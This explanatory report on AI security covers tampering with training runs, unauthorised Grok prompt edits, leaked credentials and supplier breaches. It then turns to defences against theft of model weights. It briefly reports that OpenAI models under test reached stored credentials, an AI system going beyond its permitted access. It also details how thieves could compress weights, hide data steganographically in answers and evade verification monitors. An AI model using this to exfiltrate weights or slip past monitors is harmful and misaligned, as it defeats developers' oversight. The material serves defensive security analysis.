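The colleagues also accuse Tian of swapping one model for another. He was leading a text-to-image project and put a demonstration model on an internal server for colleagues to try. They allege that it was really PixArt, which anyone could download, and that the demonstration secretly added the word "City" to every request to disguise PixArt's pictures. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. 凤凰网科技 had received no response from Tian or ByteDance to the new allegations when it published. If the allegations are true, the team spent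 months testing a different model from the one being trained and could not have found this out from the weekly progress reports.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. Grok had been naming both as leading sources of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025). xAI removed the instruction.

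The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has often promoted, in replies about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

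Chatbots usually vary their answers, but these answers kept making nearly the same points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. She also thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. That seems likely, and it is worrying because an edit that affected only questions about South Africa would have reached fewer people but might have lasted for weeks.

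xAI explained itself late the next day. It said that the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. VentureBeat quotes the statement at length and points out that it names nobody and gives no technical detail. Newsday's report attributes the edit to an employee. This is a reasonable reading, because xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but the quoted statement never quite identifies an employee as the culprit. Grok also produced a reply blaming a "rogue employee". That is no evidence at all, since nothing suggests that the chatbot could see the company's internal logs.

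Almost everything known about who edited the prompt comes from xAI. Musk's public views explain why many people suspected an order from above, but they do not show who made the edit. An outsider would need the edit log and approval records to find out, and xAI has published neither.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

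xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub almost at once. One line read "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." On 15 May, the day after the unauthorised edit, Grok had cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may have been a side effect of the edit, which reportedly included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. But the published prompt contained a milder version of the same idea, so xAI's approved instructions may have contributed too.

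Nobody outside xAI can easily check whether it made review compulsory. The next public failure came within two months, on 8 July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters noticed the line, and xAI deleted it on 8 July. In an apology on 12 July, however, xAI mainly blamed an update to other code that fed instructions to the bot, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering.

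xAI did not say that anyone had bypassed review this time. Either reviewers approved the update without seeing the danger, or nobody reviewed it properly. Compulsory review would have helped only in the second case. Publication let outsiders read one questionable instruction, but it could not warn them about instructions that reached Grok by another route.

xAI's promise of a monitoring team looks weakest. The company said the faulty July update was active for 16 hours. In May, before making that promise, it fixed the prompt on the same day as the edit, within about 21 hours. A team may well have been on duty in July, but if so, it didn't make the response much faster.

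### Unsanctioned or merely undisclosed?

A change is unsanctioned if it did not get approval from the process responsible for giving it, and undisclosed if the model's users do not know about it. The February edit was both, if Babuschkin's account is right. The July update was apparently sanctioned, but users learned of it only from its effects.

It is less clear whether anyone changed Grok's answers about Musk and Trump without permission. The Decoder reports that they stayed softer even after xAI removed the February instruction. Tests in April found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI might have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way, and could have approved either change. Or the new answers may have been an accidental result of ordinary updates. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called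 for more openness about these other controls.

When people asked Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, for its opinion on a contentious subject such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. This looked like loyalty to the company's owner, but the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour, found no instruction for it in the system prompt and thought it was probably unintended. xAI later gave a similar explanation. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok, built by xAI, and so it looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt telling Grok to do its own analysis.

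If that explanation is correct, nobody made an unauthorised change, and access control could not have prevented the behaviour. Users noticed it because Grok displayed its searches. If the same tendency had been built into the weights, there would have been no search to display, and users would have seen only an answer that happened to agree with Musk. They could not have told whether a rogue engineer had trained it in, an executive had ordered it, or it had emerged by accident.

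Tian said the intern he targeted had administrator rights and was therefore "more above-board" in stopping other people's jobs. Those rights let the intern stop the jobs, but they do not mean that anyone had approved doing so. To capture this difference, a log would need to record who approved the action and why, as well as which account acted and whether it had permission.

### Prompts, code and weights

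The three kinds of change differ a good deal in how easily someone can spot and undo them.

| What changes | How someone might notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone with access can read it; a broad change may alter answers to every user within hours | Restore the old text; new answers follow at once |
| Training code | Comparing it with an approved copy reveals the edit; otherwise the damage may look like hardware trouble | Restore the code, then repeat any training done with the altered version |
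| Weights | Nobody can read them like text; a hash reveals a change if someone kept a trusted one, but behavioural tests may not | Restore a clean copy, if one exists and someone knows which copy is clean |

An attacker who wants a quick effect would probably edit the prompt, as the May edit illustrates, but that effect is also the shortest-lived once someone notices. The effects of changes to training code last longer because the weights keep what they learned even after engineers repair the code. The hardest part of the repair may be finding out when the tampering started. If the ByteDance colleagues are right that it began in March, a team that discarded only the June and July checkpoints would have kept some damaged ones.

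The colleagues say Tian mixed random noise into the weights of an existing language model that LlamaGen used to interpret text, then rescaled the weights so that their overall size looked normal. A check of overall size would have missed the change, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would have exposed it immediately.

The engineer in charge of LlamaGen eventually downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, and the problem disappeared. Nobody worked out what had been wrong with the old copy. According to the colleagues, the tampering then continued for months on a much larger project.

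## What have exposed credentials and suppliers given away?

According to ByteDance and xAI, the people who tampered with their systems did so deliberately. Developers have also lost control of models and data through carelessness, when an employee published a working credential or a supplier left files unprotected. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, a key or a specially made link. Many systems accept a credential from anyone who presents it, so a stranger who finds one gets the same access as its owner.

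### How one link exposed 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI research division had a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that offered free image-recognition models through a download link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In June 2023 the security company Wiz, which was scanning the internet for misconfigured storage, found that the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files in the same storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that these files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

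The address worked because it ended in a shared access signature (SAS) token, a piece of text that sets out what anyone holding the link may do. The token includes a cryptographic signature that only someone with the storage account's master key could have made. Azure checks this signature, but not the visitor's identity, and then allows whatever the token permits. The person who creates the link chooses its scope, permissions and expiry date.

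| Setting | What Azure allows | What Microsoft's link had | What sharing the models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One file, one container of files, or the whole account | The whole account | The model files |
| Permission | Anything from read-only to full control | Full control, including overwriting and deleting | Reading |
| Expiry | Any date | 6 October 2051 | A date when someone would review it |

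It is unclear why anyone chose full control. Microsoft (2023) said only that a researcher had inadvertently included the token. Perhaps the team made the link for its own work, which required adding and replacing files, and then pasted the same link into the public page.

### Why the link stayed open

A link to the account first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it by 30 years. Microsoft revoked it on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Wiz gives the permissions only for the version it found, so the exposure lasted about two years and eleven months if the first version gave the same access, or about 20 months if it gave less.

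An expiry date is meant to make somebody check whether access is still needed. In this case, somebody probably noticed that the download had stopped working and made sure it would keep working in future.

Administrators could hardly have discovered the link from within Azure, because the storage account would have appeared private to anyone who inspected it. When a user creates this type of link, the browser downloads the master key and computes the signature on the user's own computer, so Azure has no record of how many links exist, who made them or what they allow. An administrator can switch on logging to see which links people use, but must do so separately for each storage account and pay according to the traffic. The logs do not show links that nobody has used yet.

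Azure also has no way to revoke just one link of this type, so the administrator has to replace the master key, which disables every other link signed with it. Microsoft's public page seems to have had no working download link for 13 days after the company replaced the key.

Microsoft had a better chance of finding the link on GitHub, where it rescans the public code of all its own organisations for secrets. Its scanner detected the link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. GitHub runs a separate scanner, which at the time flagged links to especially sensitive files such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft has since widened that check to any link with excessive permissions or too distant an expiry date. This seems a better test, because a scanner can read the permissions and expiry date from the link without assessing the files behind it.

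Microsoft said that neither Azure nor SAS tokens were flawed, and that users should treat the tokens as secrets and limit them to an hour or less. Wiz disagrees and considers this type of token unsafe for sharing files with outsiders. Wiz has the stronger case, because a link that expires after an hour is useless on a public page, and Azure had accepted one that would last about 30 years. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account. The same careless link would then have exposed nothing private, although strangers could still have overwritten the models.

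### How write permission threatens the models

The link compromised confidentiality by exposing employees' messages and passwords in the backups, though Microsoft's investigation concluded that no customer data was exposed and that no other internal services were at risk. Because the link gave full control rather than read-only access, it also threatened integrity. A stranger could have replaced the models that Microsoft was telling people to download.

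Wiz was most concerned about malicious code. The models came in a file format based on pickle, which stores Python data and can include code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker could have added such code to every model in the account and infected the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page.

The same permission would have let an attacker replace the weights without changing the code. Users might then have received an image-recognition model that worked normally but had a backdoor, such as one that made it misread any picture containing a particular mark. Software that scans for malicious code would not have detected the backdoor, because it would have been in the weights.

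Nobody has reported any tampering, but Microsoft did not say whether it had compared the model files with clean copies. Access logs could have helped only if someone had turned them on beforehand. If the GitHub page had listed a hash for each model, users could have checked their downloads against it. An intruder with the storage link could have changed the models but not the page, unless a password in the backups also gave access to it.

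### Tokens for Hugging Face in public code

These were research models with a fairly specialised audience. Five months after Wiz's discovery, a researcher at the security company Lasso found that strangers could have altered some of the most popular open models.

The models were on Hugging Face, which at the time hosted more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets. Programs log in to the site with an access token, a string of characters used in place of a password. Programmers sometimes write the token directly into their code for convenience, then publish the code. In November 2023, Lanyado searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens and checked which ones still worked (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023).

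| What Lanyado found | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid tokens | 1,681 |
| Organisations whose accounts the tokens reached | 723 |
| Tokens with write permission | 655 |
| Tokens with write permission for an organisation's files | 77 |
| Widely downloaded datasets that the tokens could change | 14 |

About 39 per cent of the valid tokens could therefore write as well as read. Many of these probably belonged to individuals who had little worth stealing. The 77 tokens for organisations were far more dangerous, since some gave full access to the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, whose models had millions of downloads. Lanyado demonstrated this access by creating an empty entry called "test" in Meta's Llama account. Lasso sells security products and describes the danger in dramatic terms, but the test is strong evidence that an outsider could write to the account.

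An intruder who used one of these tokens would have looked like its rightful owner, and people would have downloaded the altered model from its official page. Tampering with the datasets would have been a less direct way to compromise models. Each dataset had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and an intruder might not have needed to change much, since 250 planted documents were enough for a crude backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

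Lanyado reports that read-only tokens were also enough to take more than 10,000 private models. Some access came from tokens that belonged to organisations rather than individual users, which Hugging Face had supposedly retired. These tokens could no longer write, but Lanyado used one to download a private model from Microsoft. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and many others revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard from Lasso, but this could not undo anything already done with them. Lasso had looked for exposed tokens, not altered models, so its study can't show whether someone else had found the tokens first.

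### Hugging Face's own store of secrets

In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed a possible leak from Spaces, its service for running users' small AI applications. These applications often need credentials for other services, which users store with Hugging Face as "secrets". This is much safer than writing the credentials into public code, but one intrusion can expose many users' credentials at once.

In a disclosure quoted by TechTarget, Hugging Face said it had detected unauthorised access and had "suspicions" that an intruder could have reached some secrets, but it did not say how many. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them, notified the affected users and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities. It could not revoke credentials for other companies' services, so users had to replace those themselves.

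SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company also removed organisation tokens to make actions easier to trace. A token shared by a whole organisation doesn't show which person used it. Hugging Face also planned to phase out its read and write tokens in favour of fine-grained ones, which can limit a program to the files it needs. If a programmer publishes a fine-grained token by mistake, whoever finds it can do less with it.

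Better tokens don't stop people from publishing them. The security company Tenable (2025) found a Hugging Face token with privileged permissions in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, a project that develops models that handle images and text. The project's maintainers did not respond to Tenable, which advised everyone to treat all models from three associated Hugging Face organisations as untrusted until somebody fixed the problem. Tenable did not report that anyone had altered a model, but nobody could rule it out while the token still worked.

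In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested reached stored credentials at both OpenAI and Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

### Training-data suppliers

Suppliers can expose a developer's confidential material even if the developer protects its own credentials. Scale AI, which AI developers pay to produce and label training data, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a 2025 investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents. They contained internal instructions, training data and other project materials, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google's work.

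Anyone with the link could open the files, so the links worked much like Microsoft's SAS token. Some files could also be edited. If those included instructions for people who label data or rate a model's answers, an outsider could have changed what the raters rewarded, and so what the model learned, without access to the developer's systems. TechRepublic does not report that anyone did this. A careful client might notice odd ratings, but a small change in wording could look like an ordinary revision.

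The 2026 breach at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor, a $10 billion start-up, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, which developers download millions of times a day. The code collected credentials from the computers that ran it. It was removed within hours of its discovery, but Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

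It is much less certain what the attackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claims. Reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects were unconfirmed in early April.

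TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. None of this proves that training methods leaked, since a cautious customer would investigate whether or not they had.

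The reports about Mercor describe copying, and none describes anyone altering the data Mercor delivered. But Banerjee pointed out that an attacker needs inside access to poison post-training data, and a breach of this kind could provide it. The intruder might never have to enter the developer's own network, in which case the developer would have to detect the change from the data it received.

### Did outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos model?

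In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company offered it only to about 40 selected organisations. Fortune had already revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic left information about it in a publicly accessible data store. Fortune (2026) compared the lapse to accidental exposures at Apple and Google and wrote that AI coding tools were probably making the problem worse, since they can automate the search for exposed files.

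On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This evidence makes the basic claim fairly convincing. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no indication the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

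How the group got in is less certain, because the details come from Bloomberg and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed them. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials for its systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If so, the Mercor breach did expose something useful about a customer, and the contract worker's conduct makes this partly an insider case.

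Guessing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model. If Bloomberg's report is right, the contractor's credentials may have passed authentication, but either the system did not check whether they allowed access to Mythos or the contractor's permissions were much too broad. Anthropic may have relied partly on outsiders not knowing the model's address, which fails once someone guesses it.

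Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, although Fortune's headline used the word "leaked". The group could send Mythos questions but could not retrain it or keep a copy, and Anthropic could cut off its access. It had reportedly not used the model for hacking. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have breached the model. The worry is reasonable, but he offered no evidence for it. He argued more plausibly that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

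Outside researchers got into Anthropic's business systems that October, this time to test them. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that their AI agents found a way in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, relays Anthropic's statement that the researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data, but no source code or weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

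## Which controls keep weights from being copied?

Most uses of a model's weights don't require anyone to read the whole file, as RAND points out, so a developer can restrict who gets a readable copy. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves, which slows copying because the file is so large.

### Fewer copies, with the keys kept elsewhere

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies, since a thief can choose the least protected one. A developer can keep its weights on a few monitored systems, delete checkpoints it no longer needs and search its network for stray copies. Having fewer copies does not protect the ones that remain.

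Encryption protects stored copies of the weights. The developer encrypts the file with a secret key and keeps the key in a separate system, which releases it only to approved machines and records every request. Someone who steals a drive or downloads a backup can't read the file without the key. The developer can also make old copies useless by destroying their key.

However, a machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model in the ordinary way, so anyone who controls that machine can copy them from its memory. An attacker with an administrator's stolen credentials might also obtain the decryption key from the key system.

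### Letting researchers use weights they can't download

A researcher can compare two checkpoints without access to either file by sending the job to a program that has permission to read the weights. The program runs the test and returns the scores. A thief with the researcher's password could then run tests but not download the model. RAND includes such interfaces among its measures for SL3.

Protection against copying depends on what the interface lets users do. If researchers can run any code on a machine that holds the weights, that code can copy them. If the interface returns large amounts of the model's internal data, a patient user might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. For the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes banning interactive coding on machines that hold the weights and requiring every program to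 be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there.

This would be a heavy burden on people who study a model's internal activity, whose methods have so far been the best at finding planted objectives. They could test ideas on less sensitive models, but each new tool would have to pass review before they used it on the model that mattered most.

### Requiring two people for an export

Sometimes a copy of the weights has to leave, perhaps for a second data centre. Under multi-party authorisation, an employee files a request that names the checkpoint, the destination and the reason, and a second employee checks it. The key system releases the key only when it has both approvals. In a stricter version, each person holds part of the key, and neither part works alone.

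In Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2 per cent chance of being willing to leak the weights, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is willing and a 26 per cent chance that at least two are. For ten employees, the chances are 18 per cent and 1.6 per cent. Two willing employees would also have to find each other. Like Nevo's numbers, these are illustrative and assume that people decide independently.

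Requiring a second person to approve weight exports adds very little if that person approves requests without reading them. It also does little to stop an outsider who has taken over two accounts, or a thief who bypasses the export procedure and copies the weights from a running machine.

### Chips that hide the weights from their own computer

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, it would work roughly like this:

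1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip, which lets the chip prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts up, it records what software it has loaded and signs the record.
3. The developer's key system checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
4. The chip shuts the surrounding computer out of its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
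5. The chip encrypts whatever it sends out, including data for neighbouring chips.

With confidential computing, an administrator with full control of the computer would see only scrambled data, and so would someone tapping the cables. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among security priorities and a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, eighth.

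Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and that chipmakers' commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. They also warned that an attacker who controls the surrounding computer could cause a leak by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. One remedy is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another, which would not require the chipmaker's help, is to merge operations into larger blocks that the developer has checked in advance.

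Even a perfect chip would leave some ways to copy the weights. Someone who tampered with it at the factory could bypass every other protection, and approved software might contain a mistake. The model's answers also have to leave the chip in readable form to be usable.

### How an egress limit works

An egress limit restricts how quickly data can leave, so it is useful even if the other controls have failed and a thief has reached the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights might be much easier to secure than the emails or source code that companies usually try to protect, because weights are far larger.

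As an illustration, take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. If the limit lets out one megabyte a second, copying it takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

If the thief first compresses the file tenfold, copying it takes 1.2 days, and the developer has to notice and stop the theft within that time. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, so a limit on transfer speed is of little use to a company that isn't watching its traffic.

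The limit on outbound data also has to cover all network exits together, because ten exits with separate limits can let out ten times as much as one. It should be hard to switch off, since an attacker who has broken into the network may be able to change its settings. It does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls them preliminary. If monitoring detects unusual traffic that might be a theft, security systems can block it. At that stage the limits apparently served partly to detect theft. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected, even with much of the company's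 network compromised. It gave no figure, but said that setting the limits had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

These limits were among more than 100 controls, which also included two-party authorisation for access to weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved software. The aim was to stop attackers other than states, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company expected its first version to be imperfect.

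### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can accept much more damage to the model and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller a thief could therefore make the file.

Brown and colleagues compressed a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. At 1.15 bits per weight, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6 per cent lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A model with random weights, given the same retraining, did no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved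 most of the original model's knowledge.

They also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, but the evidence is weaker. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they found that the weights stayed close to the originals even when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each, but close weights do not guarantee a working model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which they retrained on much less data, scored 48.5 per cent on the knowledge test when compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, compared with 34.0 per cent for a standard method. Neither score is close to that of the uncompressed model.

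The table applies these figures to the one-terabyte example. That file already uses 8 bits per weight rather than 16, so a thief could compress it by only half the ratios Brown and colleagues give.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time to leave at 1 MB a second | Limit that makes the theft take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no compression) | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 32 kB a second |
| 1.15 (worked on a small model) | 144 GB | 1.7 days | 4.6 kB a second |
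| 0.8 (tenfold) | 100 GB | 1.2 days | 3.2 kB a second |
| 0.1 (suggested for large models) | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 0.4 kB a second |

A developer should base its limit on the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, and allow a wide margin because nobody knows how small that is for a leading model. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 10 per cent, an invented figure, stealing the uncompressed weights succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and compressing them to 1.15 bits per weight raises that to 84 per cent.

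Brown and colleagues also examined three defences. A developer can make its weights harder to compress, keep changing them to hinder a slow theft, or add a forensic watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model. They preferred the watermark, which is cheap and reasonably hard to remove but helps only after a theft.

### Why a public service can't cut its output to nothing

An output limit of a few kilobytes a second would stop a public service from working. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users would therefore need 300 gigabytes a day, or 3.5 megabytes a second. That is over 100 times the rate needed to copy out an uncompressed terabyte of weights in a year.

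A thief can't use all of that traffic. If the developer inspects what leaves, the thief has to hide the stolen data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through accounts the thief controls. Suppose the thief has 25,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's distillation campaign, and can use a tenth of each answer. For the file at 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take

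144 GB ÷ (25,000 × 30 kB × 0.1) = 1,920 days,

or a little over five years. By then the model would be worthless. The thief would do much better with images, voice or video, which give more room to hide data. Half an hour of speech takes up several megabytes, over a hundred times as much as ten pages of text. A developer could reasonably set separate limits for each kind of output, and it has another reason to look for fake accounts.

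### Checking answers for hidden data

Developers can also check whether the model would really have given a particular answer, using the method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, conversation and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to choose different tokens at least some of the time.

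The developer logs each question, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server takes a random sample from the log and recalculates the answers, and security staff investigate any that differ too much from the logged versions. Checking takes less computation than generating the answers, because the server already has the complete text and can check every token in one pass. The sample can also be small. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent carry hidden data, a random 100,000 will include about 1,000 that do.

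Answers that haven't been tampered with don't always match, though, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. A thief can hide data in the choice of those tokens, so the check can limit the leak but not stop it.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data a thief could send without triggering the check. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, that maximum was less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked server could leak, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. A thief who could otherwise copy a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. They expect real thieves to send less than the maximum. But the estimate leaves out compression, and shrinking the file sevenfold, as in the 1.15-bit example, would cut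 200 days to about a month.

The result also depends on the thief being unable to alter the log, reach the second server or predict which answers that server will check. Rinberg and colleagues exclude other ways of getting the weights out, such as signals hidden in the timing of messages. The check can also reveal ordinary software faults.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the main result suggests. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is 100 times lower. If the rate applies to each token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off at least one alarm about 5 per cent of the time at the lower rate and over 99 per cent of the time at the higher one. At either rate, a large service would produce too many alarms for its security staff to review unless they combined the evidence from many answers.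 Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine it.

### What verification still misses

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr took up this problem in October 2026 in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

They first tried the earlier method with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token rated "dangerous". Within 250 answers, it had raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest runs on every model. It also missed every attack by a thief who could not see the seed. They chose the alarm rule themselves, so this does not rule out the whole approach, but it does show that a developer can't use the method without further work.

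Their replacement keeps a running score that rises when answers contain more mismatches than usual, especially mismatches that rounding errors cannot easily explain. They designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs, provided that the service and its users' questions stay similar to those used to calibrate it. It raised no false alarms in their tests.

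The detection method's success depended on whether thieves knew the seed. A thief who knows it can limit changes to tokens where two choices were almost tied, which is also where ordinary rounding errors occur.

| Model | Without the seed: answers before the alarm (median) | With the seed: highest leak tested, in bits per token | With the seed: attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
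| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The method caught every attack without the seed. The last two models in the table produce more rounding errors, which makes theft harder to detect. Both send each token through only some of their parts, as many large models do, but four models are too few to show that this design causes the extra errors.

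Leaking an uncompressed terabyte of weights at 0.03 bits per token would take about 260 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in the experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leaks at this rate may be too slow for bulk theft but could still carry small secrets. A developer that relies on verification should therefore keep passwords and keys off the servers that answer customers.

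Developers can also make theft harder by generating the random numbers on a separate machine, so that the seed never reaches a compromised server. They can stop reporting the probabilities of alternative tokens, which the thief in these experiments needed to decode the hidden data. Anthropic's service already omits these probabilities. A thief could work without them, but more slowly.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

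Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard combines most of these controls. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 as additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. They concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

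The draft describes a network with no outside connection, containing smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the few programs that need to read them. A hardware device caps how much data can leave each enclave, so even a thief who controls all the software can't raise the limit. The draft gives no number for the cap and acknowledges that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. To save capacity, an enclave could pass on only the model's final answer, without its written reasoning.

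Each enclave has to fit in one building. Data too large to send under the bandwidth cap travels on encrypted drives, which is a problem for companies that train one model across several sites. With a cap of one megabyte a second, sending a one-terabyte update would take 11.6 days. One suggestion is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day, though its proposers call the idea speculative.

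Many of the remaining controls concern people and buildings. At least two specially vetted people must be present in the protected rooms, which are shielded against stray radio signals and normally have no windows. Microphones and wireless devices are banned, a rule that would have covered the recorder found at OpenAI. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

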